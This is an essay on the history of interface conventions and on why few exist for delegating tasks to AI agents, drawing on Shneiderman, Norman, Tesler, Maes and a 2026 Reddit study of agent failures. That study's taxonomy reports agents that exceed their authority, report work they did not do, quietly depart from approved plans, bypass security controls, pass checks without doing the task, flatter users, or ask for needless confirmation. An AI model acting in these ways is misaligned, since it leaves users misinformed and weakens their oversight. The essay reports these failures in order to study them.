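# Why there are few interface conventions for directing AI agents, and what conventions for delegation would need

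## What operating a machine gives a user, and what handing work over takes away

An interface is the part of a machine or program through which a person directs it and finds out what it has done. Over about fifty years, designers of computer interfaces have settled on common forms such as menus, dragging, undo and the progress bar. They call such a form an interaction design pattern, meaning a named, reusable solution to a recurring design problem, with a description of the situations it suits. A pattern becomes a convention once so many products share it that users expect it in software they have never seen. The scroll bar is a convention because people learned once that dragging it down shows lower lines of text and now expect this everywhere, though nothing in the hardware requires it.

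In a growing share of computer use, the user states a goal instead of operating the machine, and an agent (software that chooses and carries out the steps itself) does the work. This is delegation, in which the user gives the system both a task and some discretion over how to do it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) points out that the discretion is unavoidable, because a request like "fix a piece of code" leaves the method open. The paper cites an analysis by the AI company Anthropic in which the share of interactions where users delegated a task to the company's coding agent rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% that August. According to *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a delegating user also decides how much autonomy to grant and rejoins the work at the points where the user kept a say.

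There are few conventions for delegating to software, and there are at least five possible explanations. Delegation may lack the qualities that made direct operation easy to standardise. Capable agents may have arrived too late and changed too fast for conventions to form. Interface researchers may have concentrated on direct operation, or the relevant knowledge may have stayed in aviation and robotics. The text box may also have made conventions look unnecessary, because a user can type anything into it. Testing the first explanation requires knowing what direct operation offers.

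### Direct manipulation

In the early 1980s Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, noticed that a few kinds of program, including full-screen text editors, the spreadsheet VisiCalc and video games, made their users enthusiastic, while most software got grudging acceptance at best. Shneiderman's *Direct Manipulation* (1983) lists what these programs had in common. The object of interest stays on the screen the whole time. The user acts on it by pointing, moving or pressing labelled buttons instead of composing commands in a special syntax. Each operation is rapid, incremental and reversible, and its effect shows at once. In a debate with Maes, published as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), Shneiderman defined "at once" as 100 milliseconds for every action.

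Shneiderman's favourite example was driving a car. The driver turns the wheel to the left, sees the scene change through the windshield, and corrects the turn while making it. In Shneiderman's view, many office systems of the day worked as if the driver had to type a command to turn thirty degrees left and then a second command to find out where the car was. Being able to undo an action easily also makes people less anxious about trying it, so they explore the program and learn it by using it.

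The definition of direct manipulation is looser than it looks. *Instrumental Interaction* (2024) observes that neither the 1983 article nor the other key publications define the "object of interest". Wixon and Good (1987), in *Interface Style and Eclecticism*, objected that real products meet the criteria only in part, since menus hide many objects, windows cover others, and some commercial systems of the time were slow. Direct manipulation is probably best treated as a matter of degree, so comparing it with delegation means asking how much of each property remains.

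### The cycle of acting and checking

A theory of action that the psychologist Donald Norman published a few years later helps explain why these properties are useful. *Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986) divides the use of any device into seven stages. A person sets a goal, forms an intention, works out a sequence of actions and executes it, then perceives the device's new state, interprets it and evaluates it against the goal. Norman considered each stage a distinct kind of work, but he did not think people go through them in strict order.

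Two gaps make the work hard. The gulf of execution lies between what the person wants and the actions the device accepts. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the device shows and what the person needs to know to judge the result. Norman illustrates both with a writer who thinks a printed letter looks wrong. The writer breaks the goal "improve the appearance" into smaller intentions, each with its own actions and checks. The writer first decides to "use block paragraphs", then to replace one formatting code with another throughout the file. To see whether the changes worked, the writer has to format and print the letter again.

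Delay widens the gulf of evaluation. Norman owned a refrigerator with two interacting temperature controls and an instruction to wait 24 hours for the temperature to settle. By the time he could see the result of an adjustment, he no longer remembered what he had changed, so he could not correct it sensibly.

Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) argued in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* that direct manipulation feels direct because it narrows both gulfs. They also distinguished interfaces that work as a conversation about a world the user cannot see from those that work as a model of that world, in which the user acts. In a model world, the user can act on whatever the computer displays, for example by dragging a file from a list to the printer. In a conversation, a person can refer back to an earlier remark but cannot operate on it.

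The three did not think the model world was better for everything. They wrote that a script is probably better for a repetitive operation, and that a description in language can cover a whole class of objects that a user would otherwise have to handle one at a time.

### Moving a trip to Lisbon

Suppose a user has booked a return flight to Lisbon and four nights in a hotel, and now needs to travel a week later. To change the trip by hand, the user opens the flight booking on the airline's site. A calendar marks the current dates. The user clicks the same weekday one week later, and the page lists that day's flights with the extra fare for each. Before paying, the user tries the new dates on the hotel's site in a second window and finds no room for the last night. The user goes back to the airline's calendar, looks for a flight home a day earlier and finds one that fits the hotel's free nights.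 The user pays the airline, then changes the hotel booking. Shneiderman sketched much of this in 1983, when he proposed that travellers book flights using a map for the cities, a calendar for the date, a clock for the time and a seating plan with the taken seats struck out.

The job takes perhaps a dozen turns of Norman's cycle, and the user can undo any turn before the payment without losing anything. The user happened to notice the problem with the last night while looking.

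Now the user types one sentence to an agent instead: "Move my Lisbon trip one week later." After a few minutes, the agent replies with the new dates.

A user who hands work over never sees the calendar, the list of fares or the full hotel, and is back to conversing about things that are hidden. The flight appears only as a word in a message, so the user cannot drag it to another day. Designers can make some of this visible again. *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) describes a web application with a built-in assistant. After the assistant changed a record, the screen jumped to the page showing the change. This let the user see the result, but not the alternatives the assistant had passed over.

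The main attraction of delegation is that one request replaces many actions. This nearly closes the gulf of execution and spares people command syntax, as Shneiderman wanted, though not by the means he had in mind. To measure the saving, Dizon and colleagues gave 73 students sixteen small jobs, such as editing a post or deleting a user, to do by hand, mainly through an assistant, or in whichever way they liked. Students with the assistant clicked, scrolled and changed pages significantly less, but the groups did not differ significantly in the time they took. That time included writing the request, waiting for the answer and checking it, so some of the effort may have shifted to those steps. Delegation also has the least to offer on jobs of a few clicks, so the result does not show how delegation would compare with working by hand on a job that takes an hour.

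Merging actions also takes the smaller intentions away from the user, which is a less visible loss. The writer in Norman's letter example forms all of these intentions, but in the Lisbon example the agent decides whether to keep the morning departure or take the cheaper evening one, and whether to shorten the stay or look for another hotel. When an automated system acts without any request, as home lighting does when it senses dusk, the user's cycle shrinks to responding to what has happened. *Human-AI Interaction* (van Berkel, Skov and Kjeldskov, 2021) calls this a "reaction cycle". Delegation falls between that and operating by hand. The user still sets the goal and evaluates the result, but loses most of the steps in between.

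Feedback also comes late, since ten minutes is six thousand times as long as Shneiderman's 100 milliseconds. Hutchins and colleagues noted that fast feedback lets people modify an action while they are still performing it. A user who first hears about the trip after it has been moved cannot do that. Norman's refrigerator problem also applies, because a user who has spent the ten minutes on something else may no longer remember clearly why they preferred one flight to another by the time there is a result to judge.

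Some actions affect other people and cannot simply be reversed. Once a booking is changed, the airline can sell the old seat and the hotel can let the old room. This is also true when users make the change by hand, but then they press the button that commits the money and know which button it is. An agent passes that point on the user's behalf. Helping users deal with mistakes afterwards is a separate design problem.

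Lastly, the same words may lead to different actions next time. A click on the 12th always selects the 12th, but the sentence about Lisbon might produce the cheapest flight on Monday and the one closest to the original hour on Friday. Current agents run on large language models, programs that generate text and actions from patterns learned in training. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) reports that when a request leaves details open, these models often fill the gaps in ways that don't hold up when the model or the wording changes. It also cites studies in which language models drawing charts made consequential choices that users did not notice. Users who cannot predict what a sentence will do have trouble forming the kind of habit the scroll bar depends on.

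### Software that already acts unseen

Delegation lacks most of what made direct operation easy to learn and to copy from one product to another. But conventions can still form where the user is absent and the results come late, as they have in ordinary software. A mail rule files messages unattended for years. A macro, which is a recorded series of commands, packs many actions into one. A scheduled job runs at three in the morning and may send a payment that no one can reverse. Users recognise the forms of all three from one program to the next. Four of the five properties that delegation removes were already missing from some of this software, and designers found a standard way to handle each loss.

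| What the user loses | Older software with the same loss | The usual form |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of the objects | Mail rule | A condition paired with an action |
| Separate control of each step | Macro | Record, stop, play |
| Immediate feedback | Long file copy, print job | Progress bar, queue |
| Easy reversal | Permanent deletion, payment | A request to confirm |
| The same result from the same command | Hardly any that also acts unseen | None settled |

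Agents differ in the last row. Mittal and colleagues describe traditional automated systems as working within fixed sets of actions and predefined workflows. Shneiderman, a sceptic about agents, approves of that kind of automation in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* (1997), citing macros with unvarying sequences, buttons that store a radio station, and software that starts jobs at regular intervals. Shneiderman objects to programs that infer what the user wants, judging that even occasional wrong inferences quickly make users distrust them.

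A user can settle everything of substance when writing a mail rule, so the designer mostly needs to provide a good form for writing it. An agent goes on deciding after the user has left, so the user needs ways to state the task and its limits at the start, to follow the agent or hear from it along the way, and to find out at the end what it decided. This discretion creates more places where a convention would help, and it also weakens existing conventions. A progress bar works for a file copy because the program can count the bytes that remain, but an agent that is still choosing its steps has no such total to display.

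For these reasons the agent's discretion looks more important than the delay or the user's absence, but mail rules and macros are also older and simpler than agents, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of discretion from those of age and simplicity. Discretion becomes hard to design for when it is combined with the other losses, so that the software makes a choice the user did not see and acts on it before the user can object. A search engine uses a great deal of judgement in ranking pages, yet its box and list of results are well-settled conventions because the user still picks the page. Spelling correction in a word processor also guesses, but it does so in view, one word at a time, and the writer can undo each change.

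User complaints partly fit this account. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way its user had not expected. They excluded cases where the agent was not capable of the work. The remaining cases included agents that exceeded their authority or misreported what they had done. When the researchers asked 73 experienced users about such failures, the ones users rated most severe were also those they thought hardest to notice. The researchers were looking for departures from expectation, so their study cannot show that discretion causes more trouble than delay. One of the failures participants had met most often, an agent continuing to run without making progress, involves waiting as much as judgement.

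Discretion does not rule out conventions, either. Pattie Maes, Shneiderman's opponent in the 1997 debate, explained software agents by comparing them to a travel agent who buys tickets knowing the client's preferences, and to a mechanic whose customer neither knows nor minds exactly how the repair is done. In both trades the customer doesn't see the work, waits for the result and leaves much to someone else's judgement, yet both have customs that strangers can rely on. A garage gives an estimate and calls before exceeding it, and drivers expect that call even from a garage they have never used.

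## How interface conventions form, and how few exist for agents

Many software conventions have known inventors, unlike the garage's phone call. Cut, copy and paste is one of the best documented, because one of its main designers later wrote its history. That history shows what a convention needs besides a good idea, and so what agents may still lack.

### From a laboratory to every Edit menu

In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart's group at the Stanford Research Institute built NLS, an early system for editing on a screen. To move a passage, an NLS user typed M for "move" and T for "text", marked the passage's beginning and end, marked the destination and confirmed. The programmer Larry Tesler, in *A Personal History of Modeless Text Editing and Cut/Copy-Paste* (2012), recalls that the passage and its destination both had to be on the screen before the user typed M. NLS also had many modes, states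 that change what the user's next action means. Someone who typed a sentence while the program was waiting for commands could do serious damage.

Tesler already knew of another way to move text. He had pasted up a printed catalogue with blades and glue, and he had seen an editor that split a move into two commands. The first removed the text and stored it, and the second inserted it. Between the two, the user could search, type or open another file. After joining Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1973, Tesler worked on an editor with Jeff Rulifson, who had designed the NLS command language as a temporary tool for testing software. In their editor, the user selects the text first and then gives the command. The program can act as soon as the command arrives, so it does not need a mode. Users can fix a wrong selection by selecting again, and they can undo a wrong command.

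Ginn and Company, a textbook publisher owned by Xerox, gave them a reason to build the editor properly. Tim Mott, an engineer at Ginn, studied how the firm's staff worked and then came to PARC to help write the program, which he named Gypsy. They tested it with users while writing it. None of Tesler's ideas for selecting a single word worked, so Mott suggested the double click. Ginn's staff had Gypsy by early 1975. The Computer History Museum's *Alto System Project* describes it as one of the earliest implementations of cut and paste, since some older editors had also moved text through a temporary store.

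Tesler's colleagues reasonably objected that a user might cut an important paragraph, forget about it and lose it by cutting something else. They also objected that the computer had to keep the cut material in memory, which was scarce. Tesler answered the first objection with undo and the second by saying that memory would get cheaper. Terry Roberts and Tom Moran later compared experienced users of eight editors, and by Tesler's account the Gypsy users finished standard tasks fastest, in two-thirds of the time that NLS users took. Gypsy could do fewer things than the other editors.

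Two later Xerox editors, BravoX and Star, let users move text in two or three strokes, where Gypsy needed four. They did this by bringing back a mode, which limited what the user could do between choosing the text and choosing its destination. But people today use Gypsy's four-stroke method, largely because of what happened at Apple.

Tesler moved to Apple in 1980 to work on the Lisa, an office computer that went on sale in 1983. *Inventing the Lisa User Interface* (Perkins, 1997) describes an early plan for each Lisa application to use the function keys in its own way, supposedly to make things easier for the user. By September 1980 the plan was the opposite. In *LISA User Interface Standards*, Atkinson (1980) wanted every Apple application to have the same "feel", so that people would have less to learn when they changed programs. An Edit menu with Cut, Copy, Paste and Undo would almost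 always be available. Atkinson also reserved eight key combinations across all applications, some of which differ from today's. Apple-Z cut the text, Apple-X pasted it and Apple-U undid the last command.

The keys changed again for the 1984 Macintosh. Gruber (2014) explains that Apple wanted each shortcut to match the initial of its command, but Cut and Copy share an initial, as do Undo and Underline, and Paste and Print. Apple settled on Z, X, C and V, four neighbouring keys on the bottom row. The letter V doesn't suggest pasting, but people learned the shortcut because it worked the same way in one program after another.

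Apple then had to persuade other companies to follow. *Inside Macintosh* (1984), Apple's manual for programmers, covers the standard Apple, File and Edit menus and cutting and pasting between documents. Addison-Wesley published Apple's interface guidelines as a book in the late 1980s. According to GUIdebook's *Apple Human Interface Guidelines*, a new version followed in 1992, and Apple later put the guidelines online and revised them for Mac OS X. IBM published a rival standard, Common User Access, in 1987, which used the Insert and Delete keys for the same editing commands. Early versions of Windows followed IBM's standard before Microsoft also adopted Apple's letter shortcuts.

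Ready-made code probably did more than the guidelines to establish conventions. Apple's Macintosh Toolbox gave programmers routines for menus, windows, scroll bars and dialog boxes. Programmers who used it got the standard menu behaviour with little effort, but had to write anything different themselves. Myers, Hudson and Pausch (2000), in *Past, present, and future of user interface software tools*, observed that virtually all applications of their day relied on a tool of this kind. They also compared past tools by the "path of least resistance" each offered developers.

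The last change was in how users described what they wanted to do. Tesler noticed that in the 1970s people wanted to move text, and cut and paste was a new way to do it, but now they say they want to cut and paste.

### What turned a solution into a convention

Five things helped this convention form. Many people had the same problem, and designers found a solution that worked when they tested it. Code made that solution the easiest one for other programmers to use. A company that controlled a platform wrote the solution down as rules and kept them up to date. Users then met the commands so often that a program without them would have seemed broken. These steps overlapped a good deal, since Atkinson was setting rules for the Lisa while Tesler was still testing its interface.

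This is one success story, much of it told by one of its main participants, so it can't show that every convention needs all five. The Xerox editors are a useful comparison because they solved the same problem in fewer strokes but lacked Apple's and Microsoft's reach. That suggests a solution's spread depends at least as much on who distributes it as on its efficiency, although users may also have valued being able to do other things between cutting and pasting.

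Input and output devices also changed little enough for habits to last. *Designing Interaction, not Interfaces*, a 2004 paper, points out that personal computers had become at least a thousand times more powerful in twenty years while these devices had hardly changed. Someone who learned to select text with a mouse in 1984 could still use that skill in 2004.

A platform owner can both promote a convention and limit its spread. In 1980, Atkinson hoped that outside companies would see an advantage in using the conventions of Apple's Lisa. A few years later, Apple made a copyright claim against Digital Research, whose GEM desktop resembled the Macintosh, and Digital Research changed GEM as part of the settlement. Apple wanted consistency among programs for its own computers, not across all computers.

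### How designers came to write patterns

Conventions are found in products, but designers also need a way to describe a solution separately from any product, and they took one from architecture. *A Pattern Language* (1977), by Christopher Alexander and colleagues, describes 253 patterns for towns, buildings and rooms. Each pattern has a name, a situation, a recurring problem, the reasons for a solution, and the solution itself, written as an instruction. It also links to the larger patterns it helps to complete and the smaller ones that complete it. "Light on two sides of every room", for example, rests on the claim that people prefer rooms with windows in two walls and tend to leave other rooms empty. Alexander's group marked each pattern with up to two asterisks to show how confident they were that every good solution would need it.

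Patterns entered software partly through interface design. In 1987 the programmers Kent Beck and Ward Cunningham wrote five patterns for laying out windows and menus, and had a program's future users design its interface using the patterns. A 1994 book of 23 patterns for structuring code made the idea famous among programmers. Jenifer Tidwell started an online collection of interface patterns in the late 1990s and developed it into the book *Designing Interfaces* (2005).

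Pattern writers in software also adopted a rule of thumb that a solution should have at least three independent uses to be called a pattern. The rule keeps writers from presenting a clever idea as established practice. It also means a catalogue normally comes after the products whose solutions it records. Tidwell, for example, could describe multi-level undo because several programs already had it.

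### Late arrival and rapid change

Agents that could do useful work across many steps reached the public recently. OpenAI released Operator, which uses a web browser, in January 2025, and Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code a month later, so both are less than two years old in December 2026. Less than two years after Ginn received Gypsy, cut and paste existed in a research centre and a publisher's office. Nobody could buy it, and the Lisa was still more than six years from release. By that measure, the shortage of conventions for agents is about what one should expect.

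The comparison makes the lack of conventions for agents look a little more excusable than it is, because software spreads much faster now. Pulling a list down to refresh it appeared in a Twitter app for the iPhone at the end of the 2000s, and only a few years later, in 2012, Apple gave developers a ready-made control for it. But refreshing a list is a small action with an obvious result, while having an agent move a trip involves many decisions.

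Agents also change while people are using them. The Lisa's interface changed quickly too, but the changes recorded in Atkinson's September 1980 document came more than two years before the computer went on sale. The document lists eight major changes in the 29 days since the previous version, including a menu bar at the top of the screen and the removal of the help facility. A company can replace an agent's underlying model after users have formed habits around the old one, and the screen may look the same afterwards.

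Mittal and colleagues encountered this when they used a language model to sort Reddit posts. A model from April 2026 did worse on their validation sample than one from November 2025. Their data also suggest that agents' behaviour changed. Between January 2025 and June 2026, failures to follow instructions and plans fell from 31.4% to 20.7% of reported failures, while the share involving runaway or wasteful work rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month. Because these are shares of a total, a fall in one kind of failure raises the share of the others even if they are no more frequent. The researchers suggest that models became better at following instructions, so users gave them larger jobs with more room for waste.

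Such changes make it risky to settle on one form early. An interface that requires the user to approve every step makes sense if agents often ignore instructions. Once agents mostly follow instructions, it becomes a nuisance, and users may start approving steps without reading them. Myers and colleagues had the same worry about tools for building interfaces, some of which solved problems that no longer mattered.

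The underlying problems may persist despite rapid change. Mittal and colleagues searched samples from every month of their data, up to about 16,000 posts, for kinds of failure they had missed, and continued until they found nothing new. People kept describing agents that overstepped, misreported or failed to stop. Because the study pooled the months, it doesn't prove that every category was present throughout, but it suggests that designers have had recurring problems to work on.

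It is less clear who could turn a solution into a default. Apple controlled the Macintosh's operating system, its Toolbox and its guidelines. For an agent, one company may supply the model, another the application, a third the operating system, and an airline or hotel the site on which the agent acts. Each can decide only part of how the agent's work appears to the user. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting language models to outside tools, leaves the user interface to each product's developers.

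In the Lisbon example, the user might try three agents from different companies. The first might show a plan before doing anything, the second might ask only before paying, and the third might move everything and send a summary. Each design could be sensible, but the user couldn't rely on what they learned from one agent when using the next.

A shared toolkit would help with only part of this. When a Macintosh user chose Cut, ordinary code removed the text the same way every time. A toolkit for agents could supply a standard payment screen and block the payment until the user pressed a button, because ordinary code can enforce both. It couldn't guarantee that the agent would mention a shorter hotel stay, because the model has to judge whether that is worth mentioning. Conventions may therefore form sooner for the parts of delegation that don't depend on the model's judgement.

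The late arrival and rapid change of agent products explain fairly well why so few conventions have settled by 2026, but they explain less well why designers had so little to start from, even though people had been building software agents and supervising automated machines for decades. If late arrival is the main cause, products should begin to converge within a few years, and there may already be one example.

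### How few forms meet the standard

A form for delegation can reasonably count as an established pattern if designers share a name for it, several companies use it in independently built products, and somebody has tested it with users. Cut, copy and paste easily meets these criteria. The name comes from publishing, Apple and Microsoft both adopted it, and researchers tested it before and after Ginn received Gypsy.

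The closest thing agents have to an interface convention is probably the plan preview, which shows the steps an agent intends to take so that the user can change or reject them. Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot all have some kind of planning mode. Mittal and colleagues also cite research on "co-planning", in which a user and an agent work out the steps together, as showing the value of seeing a plan first. But users do not yet have good reason to trust that an agent will follow the plan, and Paste would hardly have become a habit if it had sometimes inserted different text from what the user had copied. In the Reddit posts, 763 of the reported failures involved an agent departing from the expected course of the work, often from a plan that the user had approved. One user complained of approving a plan and then watching the agent quietly do something else.

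Many agents also display a trace, a record of what they did, but there is not yet a settled way for people to read one. Mittal and colleagues find that raw traces are cumbersome to inspect and leave users to work out for themselves how each action relates to the request.

The first edition of Tidwell's *Designing Interfaces* has roughly ninety patterns, from wizards and breadcrumbs to sortable tables, including a dozen that describe how people behave. A few, such as the progress indicator, cancelability, command history and macros, concern software that works for a while without the user. Lists of patterns for agents written in 2025 and 2026 tend to be much shorter. Magentic-UI, a 2025 research system from Microsoft, has six ways for a person to take part in an agent's work.

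These counts are only a rough guide, because one author may split a solution into three patterns where another would write one. Tidwell also had more than twenty years of graphical interfaces to draw on. The number of patterns matters less than whether each one appears independently in several products. Most of Tidwell's patterns came from many existing products, whereas an entry in a list for agents may describe something found in only one product or prototype.

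### What goes wrong when people delegate

The Reddit study by Mittal and colleagues, from October 2026, is the broadest attempt so far to collect users' accounts of the recurring problems that could give rise to patterns. It covers 163,487 posts by 82,951 people. The researchers read posts until they had found 120 that described a failure, 15 from each of the eight communities, and drew up categories from those. A language model then searched larger samples for failures that didn't fit the categories. This added six more, after a researcher had checked the model's suggestions.

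The resulting taxonomy, MANDATE, has 23 categories in seven groups. A language model used it to find 6,623 separate failures in the 4,367 posts that reported any.

| Group | Categories | Share of failures | What users describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 3 | 29.0% | The agent runs on without progress, wastes time or money, or stops too early |
| Adherence | 4 | 26.8% | It ignores an instruction, plans badly or departs from the plan |
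| Misrepresentation | 4 | 17.3% | It reports work it did not do or misstates what exists |
| Autonomy boundaries | 6 | 15.7% | It exceeds its task, or asks too seldom or too often |
| Social norms | 4 | 6.8% | It flatters, gives in too easily or sounds too certain |
| Exposure of information | 1 | 2.5% | It reveals data to people or tools that should not have it |
| Deceptive optimization | 1 | 1.9% | It passes a check without doing what the user wanted |

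The largest category, with 1,017 cases, was agents that kept running without making progress. The researchers had a language model compose a scenario from several of these reports. In it, a user asks an agent to add four languages to an application, comes back after twenty minutes to find no changes, and eventually hits the day's usage limit. The second-largest category, with 863 cases, was failure to follow an explicit instruction.

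These figures describe what people post about, which may be quite different from what happens most often. When the researchers compared their model's labels with those of two human readers, 95% of the failures the model labelled were correct, but it found only about two-thirds of those the readers had found. The communities were mostly for programmers and people who run language models themselves. Those for administrative work and other uses were tiny and mostly inactive, so failures in tasks such as booking a flight were unlikely to appear in the data.

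The researchers surveyed 73 users in July and August 2026 to learn how common each failure was. They first asked each participant to recall a time when an agent had gone wrong. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and together their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each participant then read short scenarios for five of the categories, and between 14 and 17 people rated each one. With these prompts, every category had happened to at least one participant. An agent had been too flattering or apologetic for 13 of the 16 people asked about it, although nobody had mentioned this unprompted. How often a failure appeared on Reddit was essentially unrelated to how many participants had experienced it.

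More severe problems tended to be harder to notice, and this finding has the most bearing on interface design. The link is fairly strong. Across the 23 categories, the correlation between the severity and noticeability rankings was −0.61, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. Participants rated an agent that bypasses security controls at 4.24 on a five-point scale of severity, and one that asks for unnecessary confirmation at 1.93. A user notices an unnecessary question straight away, but if the agent shortens the stay in Lisbon without saying so, the user may not find out until check-in.

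The ratings are partly guesses, however. Of the 365 ratings, 187 came from people who had experienced the failure, and the rest from people imagining it. Those with experience considered failures less serious. Participants may also have assumed that a failure nobody notices must be bad. The correlation is therefore better evidence of what experienced users worry about than of how much harm hidden failures do.

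Even so, it points to a difficulty that Gypsy's designers didn't have. When a user typed into the wrong mode, a researcher in the room could see the mistake and change the program the next day. If the worst failures of agents are hard to see, users won't report them reliably and designers will tend to fix the visible ones first. Watching users and collecting their reports, the usual way to find out whether a solution works, may therefore be least reliable for the most serious problems.

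In the meantime, people make up their own rules. One participant began stating the limits of each task and checking every code change instead of trusting the agent's summary. Another told the agent not to write code until they had agreed on the scope, and limited the time and number of attempts. Of the long-term remedies that participants proposed, changing the instructions was the most common, at 36%. Some of these private rules resemble early patterns because they are repeated answers to a recurring problem. But they usually stay in one person's prompts, where designers can't name them or build them into a product.

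### Research on delegated work

To see whether researchers were working on these problems, Mittal and colleagues also used AI agents to search each of the 23 categories for seven signs of an organised research community: a standard reference, a survey, a benchmark, a line of proposed remedies, a workshop, a tutorial, and a conference track or special issue. They looked for these signs because counting papers gave them little information. The search found 214 examples. Only 20 concerned an agent working for a user whose expectations were at stake. Another 146 concerned language models without such a user, and 48 did not involve language models.

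Problems that more users had experienced were generally less studied, with a correlation of −0.46 between research maturity and users' experience. Eleven of the 17 participants who rated endless running had experienced it, but the search found only one of the seven signs of research maturity, which was a few papers on remedies, none of them about delegated work. Only one of 14 had experienced an exposure of private information, yet that problem has one of the three established research communities. The greater focus on privacy isn't necessarily a mistake, because a leak can do more harm than a delay even if it happens less often.

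The researchers say that their search almost certainly missed some work. One of them checked 98 of the 214 examples and confirmed that each cited work matched the agent's description, but fully agreed with the category in only 83 cases. A category could also be empty because the agents used the wrong search terms. The count covers research activity up to September 2026 and leaves out forms that companies have developed in their products without publishing anything. It is evidence that there is little research on delegation, but only indirect evidence that there are few conventions.

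Designers can hardly share a pattern that they have no common name for, and researchers have yet to settle on names for some agent behaviours. Mittal and colleagues found no settled term for three of the 23 categories. Papers on agents that run endlessly call the problem an "infinite agentic loop", a "semantic livelock" or simply "agent loops", apparently without referring to one another. For nine other categories, the closest established term came from outside research on AI agents. "Scope creep", for work that grows beyond what was agreed, came from project management. "Conformance checking", for finding departures from a plan, came from process mining, which compares how an organisation's work was supposed to go with how it went.

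Three of the problems may lack names because the technology is new, but the other nine had names before language-model agents existed. Aviation researchers use one of the borrowed terms, "mode error", for a pilot acting as if the automation were in a different mode. Tesler was trying to prevent the same kind of error in the 1970s. Mittal and colleagues apply the term to an agent that starts rewriting a document when its user asked only for advice.

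## The software agents of the 1990s and why they left few conventions

Researchers faced these problems in the 1990s, when they built programs that sorted their users' mail, arranged their meetings and negotiated prices for second-hand CDs. Several also wrote about what users would need before they could safely hand work to such a program. Very little of this became a convention. One explanation is that interface researchers and software companies preferred direct manipulation and put their effort there. Another is that the agents did not work well enough for anyone to standardise how people used them.

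### The case for delegating

Alan Kay, who had helped develop the windowed interface at Xerox PARC, argued in a 1989 essay that people extend their reach in two ways. They manipulate tools, and they manage others who can work towards their goals, as Parry summarises it in *Manipulation versus management, tools versus agents*. Kay thought computer networks would call for management because nobody wants to spend hours looking through hundreds of networks that hold trillions of items, a reason Etzioni and Weld (1995) quote in *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*. In his view, programs running in the background would have to take on the user's goals and do the searching.

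Nicholas Negroponte, the founding director of MIT's Media Laboratory, knew how to make a bed well but was glad to leave it to somebody else, and he felt the same about filing and sorting mail. In *Less Is More*, a chapter of the 1995 book *Being Digital*, he compared the ideal interface to an English butler who knows the callers and when to disturb the master. Shared knowledge mattered more to him than intelligence. If a secretary fell ill, he wrote, it would not help if the agency sent Albert Einstein as a replacement. He also boasted of an "intelligent pager" that delivered only timely and relevant messages, which worked because only one person had its number and that person decided what to pass on.

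Pattie Maes, who led the Media Laboratory's work on software agents, was more concerned with people who had little training. In *Intelligent Software*, a 1995 article for *Scientific American*, she pointed to the video recorders around the world still blinking twelve o'clock. Under direct manipulation, nothing happens until the user starts it, and Maes thought people would soon have too many things to start and monitor. For untrained users, she argued, direct manipulation would "have to give way to some form of delegation".

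### Agents that learned by watching

Maes considered neither of the two existing ways of building an agent good enough. In the first, users wrote the agent's rules themselves, so they had to notice that a rule would help, express it in an abstract language and keep it up to date. In the second, engineers supplied the agent with knowledge about the task and the user. This took a lot of work, and the agent could not adapt when a user's habits changed. The two problems are competence and trust, according to lecture notes in Brandeis University's *Agents* on Maes's best-known article, *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994). An agent has to learn when and how to help, and its user has to feel comfortable leaving a task to it.

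Maes's solution was an agent that learned by watching its user. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes one for mail and one for a calendar. Each time the user acted on a message, the mail agent stored the action with a description of the message, including its sender, its subject words and whether the user had read it. When a new message arrived, the agent compared it with the stored cases, giving more weight to the features that had best predicted the user's past actions. It then took the most similar cases, say five, and predicted the action with the most support among them, giving closer cases more weight.

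The agent also worked out how confident it should be:

confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) ÷ (d₂/n₂)) × n/N

Here d₁ is the distance to the closest case that supports the prediction, and n₁ is the number of close cases that support it. The terms d₂ and n₂ are the same measures for cases in which the user did something else. The last term is the share of the N cases consulted that were close enough to count. Suppose the agent consults five cases and all are close. The user filed the message in four of them, the nearest at a distance of 0.2, and deleted it in the fifth, at a distance of 0.6. The agent's confidence in filing is then about 0.92. If only two of the five cases are close, one for each action at the same distances, its confidence drops to about 0.27.

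The user set two thresholds for this number. The agent suggested the action if the number was above the "tell-me" threshold. If it was also above the higher "do-it" threshold, the agent carried out the action without asking and listed it in a report the user could read at any time. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the agent in the example would file the first message itself and make no suggestion about the second. Each kind of action had its own thresholds, so a user could require more confidence for actions that were hard to reverse. A small cartoon face showed which of nine states the agent was in, such as thinking, unsure or working.

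This was a well-thought-out interface for delegation. The user could begin by receiving suggestions and give the agent more freedom later. The agent could justify a suggestion by showing similar cases where the user had done the same thing. A chart of its right and wrong predictions, plotted by confidence, helped the user choose sensible thresholds.

There was little evidence that it worked, however. Maes and Kozierok had tested both agents with simulated users and were only starting to try the calendar agent on people in their own office. Seven calendar agents worked through several months' worth of meeting problems. Their confidence became high for most of their correct predictions and stayed low for almost all the wrong ones. The researchers expected agents to take longer to learn from real people, who are less consistent.

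The method also depended on repetition. A user might file hundreds of messages from one mailing list, but will probably move a trip to Lisbon only once. For the trip, the agent would have no similar cases to consult. Its confidence would also be of little use, since it measured how well the agent could predict a habit and the user would have none.

### Selling a CD through Kasbah

Maes's group also built Kasbah, an online market in which agents bought and sold for people. Users stated what they wanted, so the agents did not need to learn their habits. In Maes's example, a user selling a copy of U2's *The Joshua Tree* tells an agent to ask for $12 at first, go no lower than $9 and finish within two months. The user also tells it to bargain hard and make its concessions near the end. The agent then negotiates with buyers or their agents. By 1997 the group had tested Kasbah with 200 people and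 was preparing a trial for all of MIT, about 15,000 people.

These few instructions cover much of what a delegation interface must. They specify the task, the limits of the agent's authority, when the work ends and even a style of bargaining. The seller cannot predict the final price but knows the lowest one in advance, so the worst the agent can do through poor judgement is sell the CD for $9 when somebody would have paid $12.

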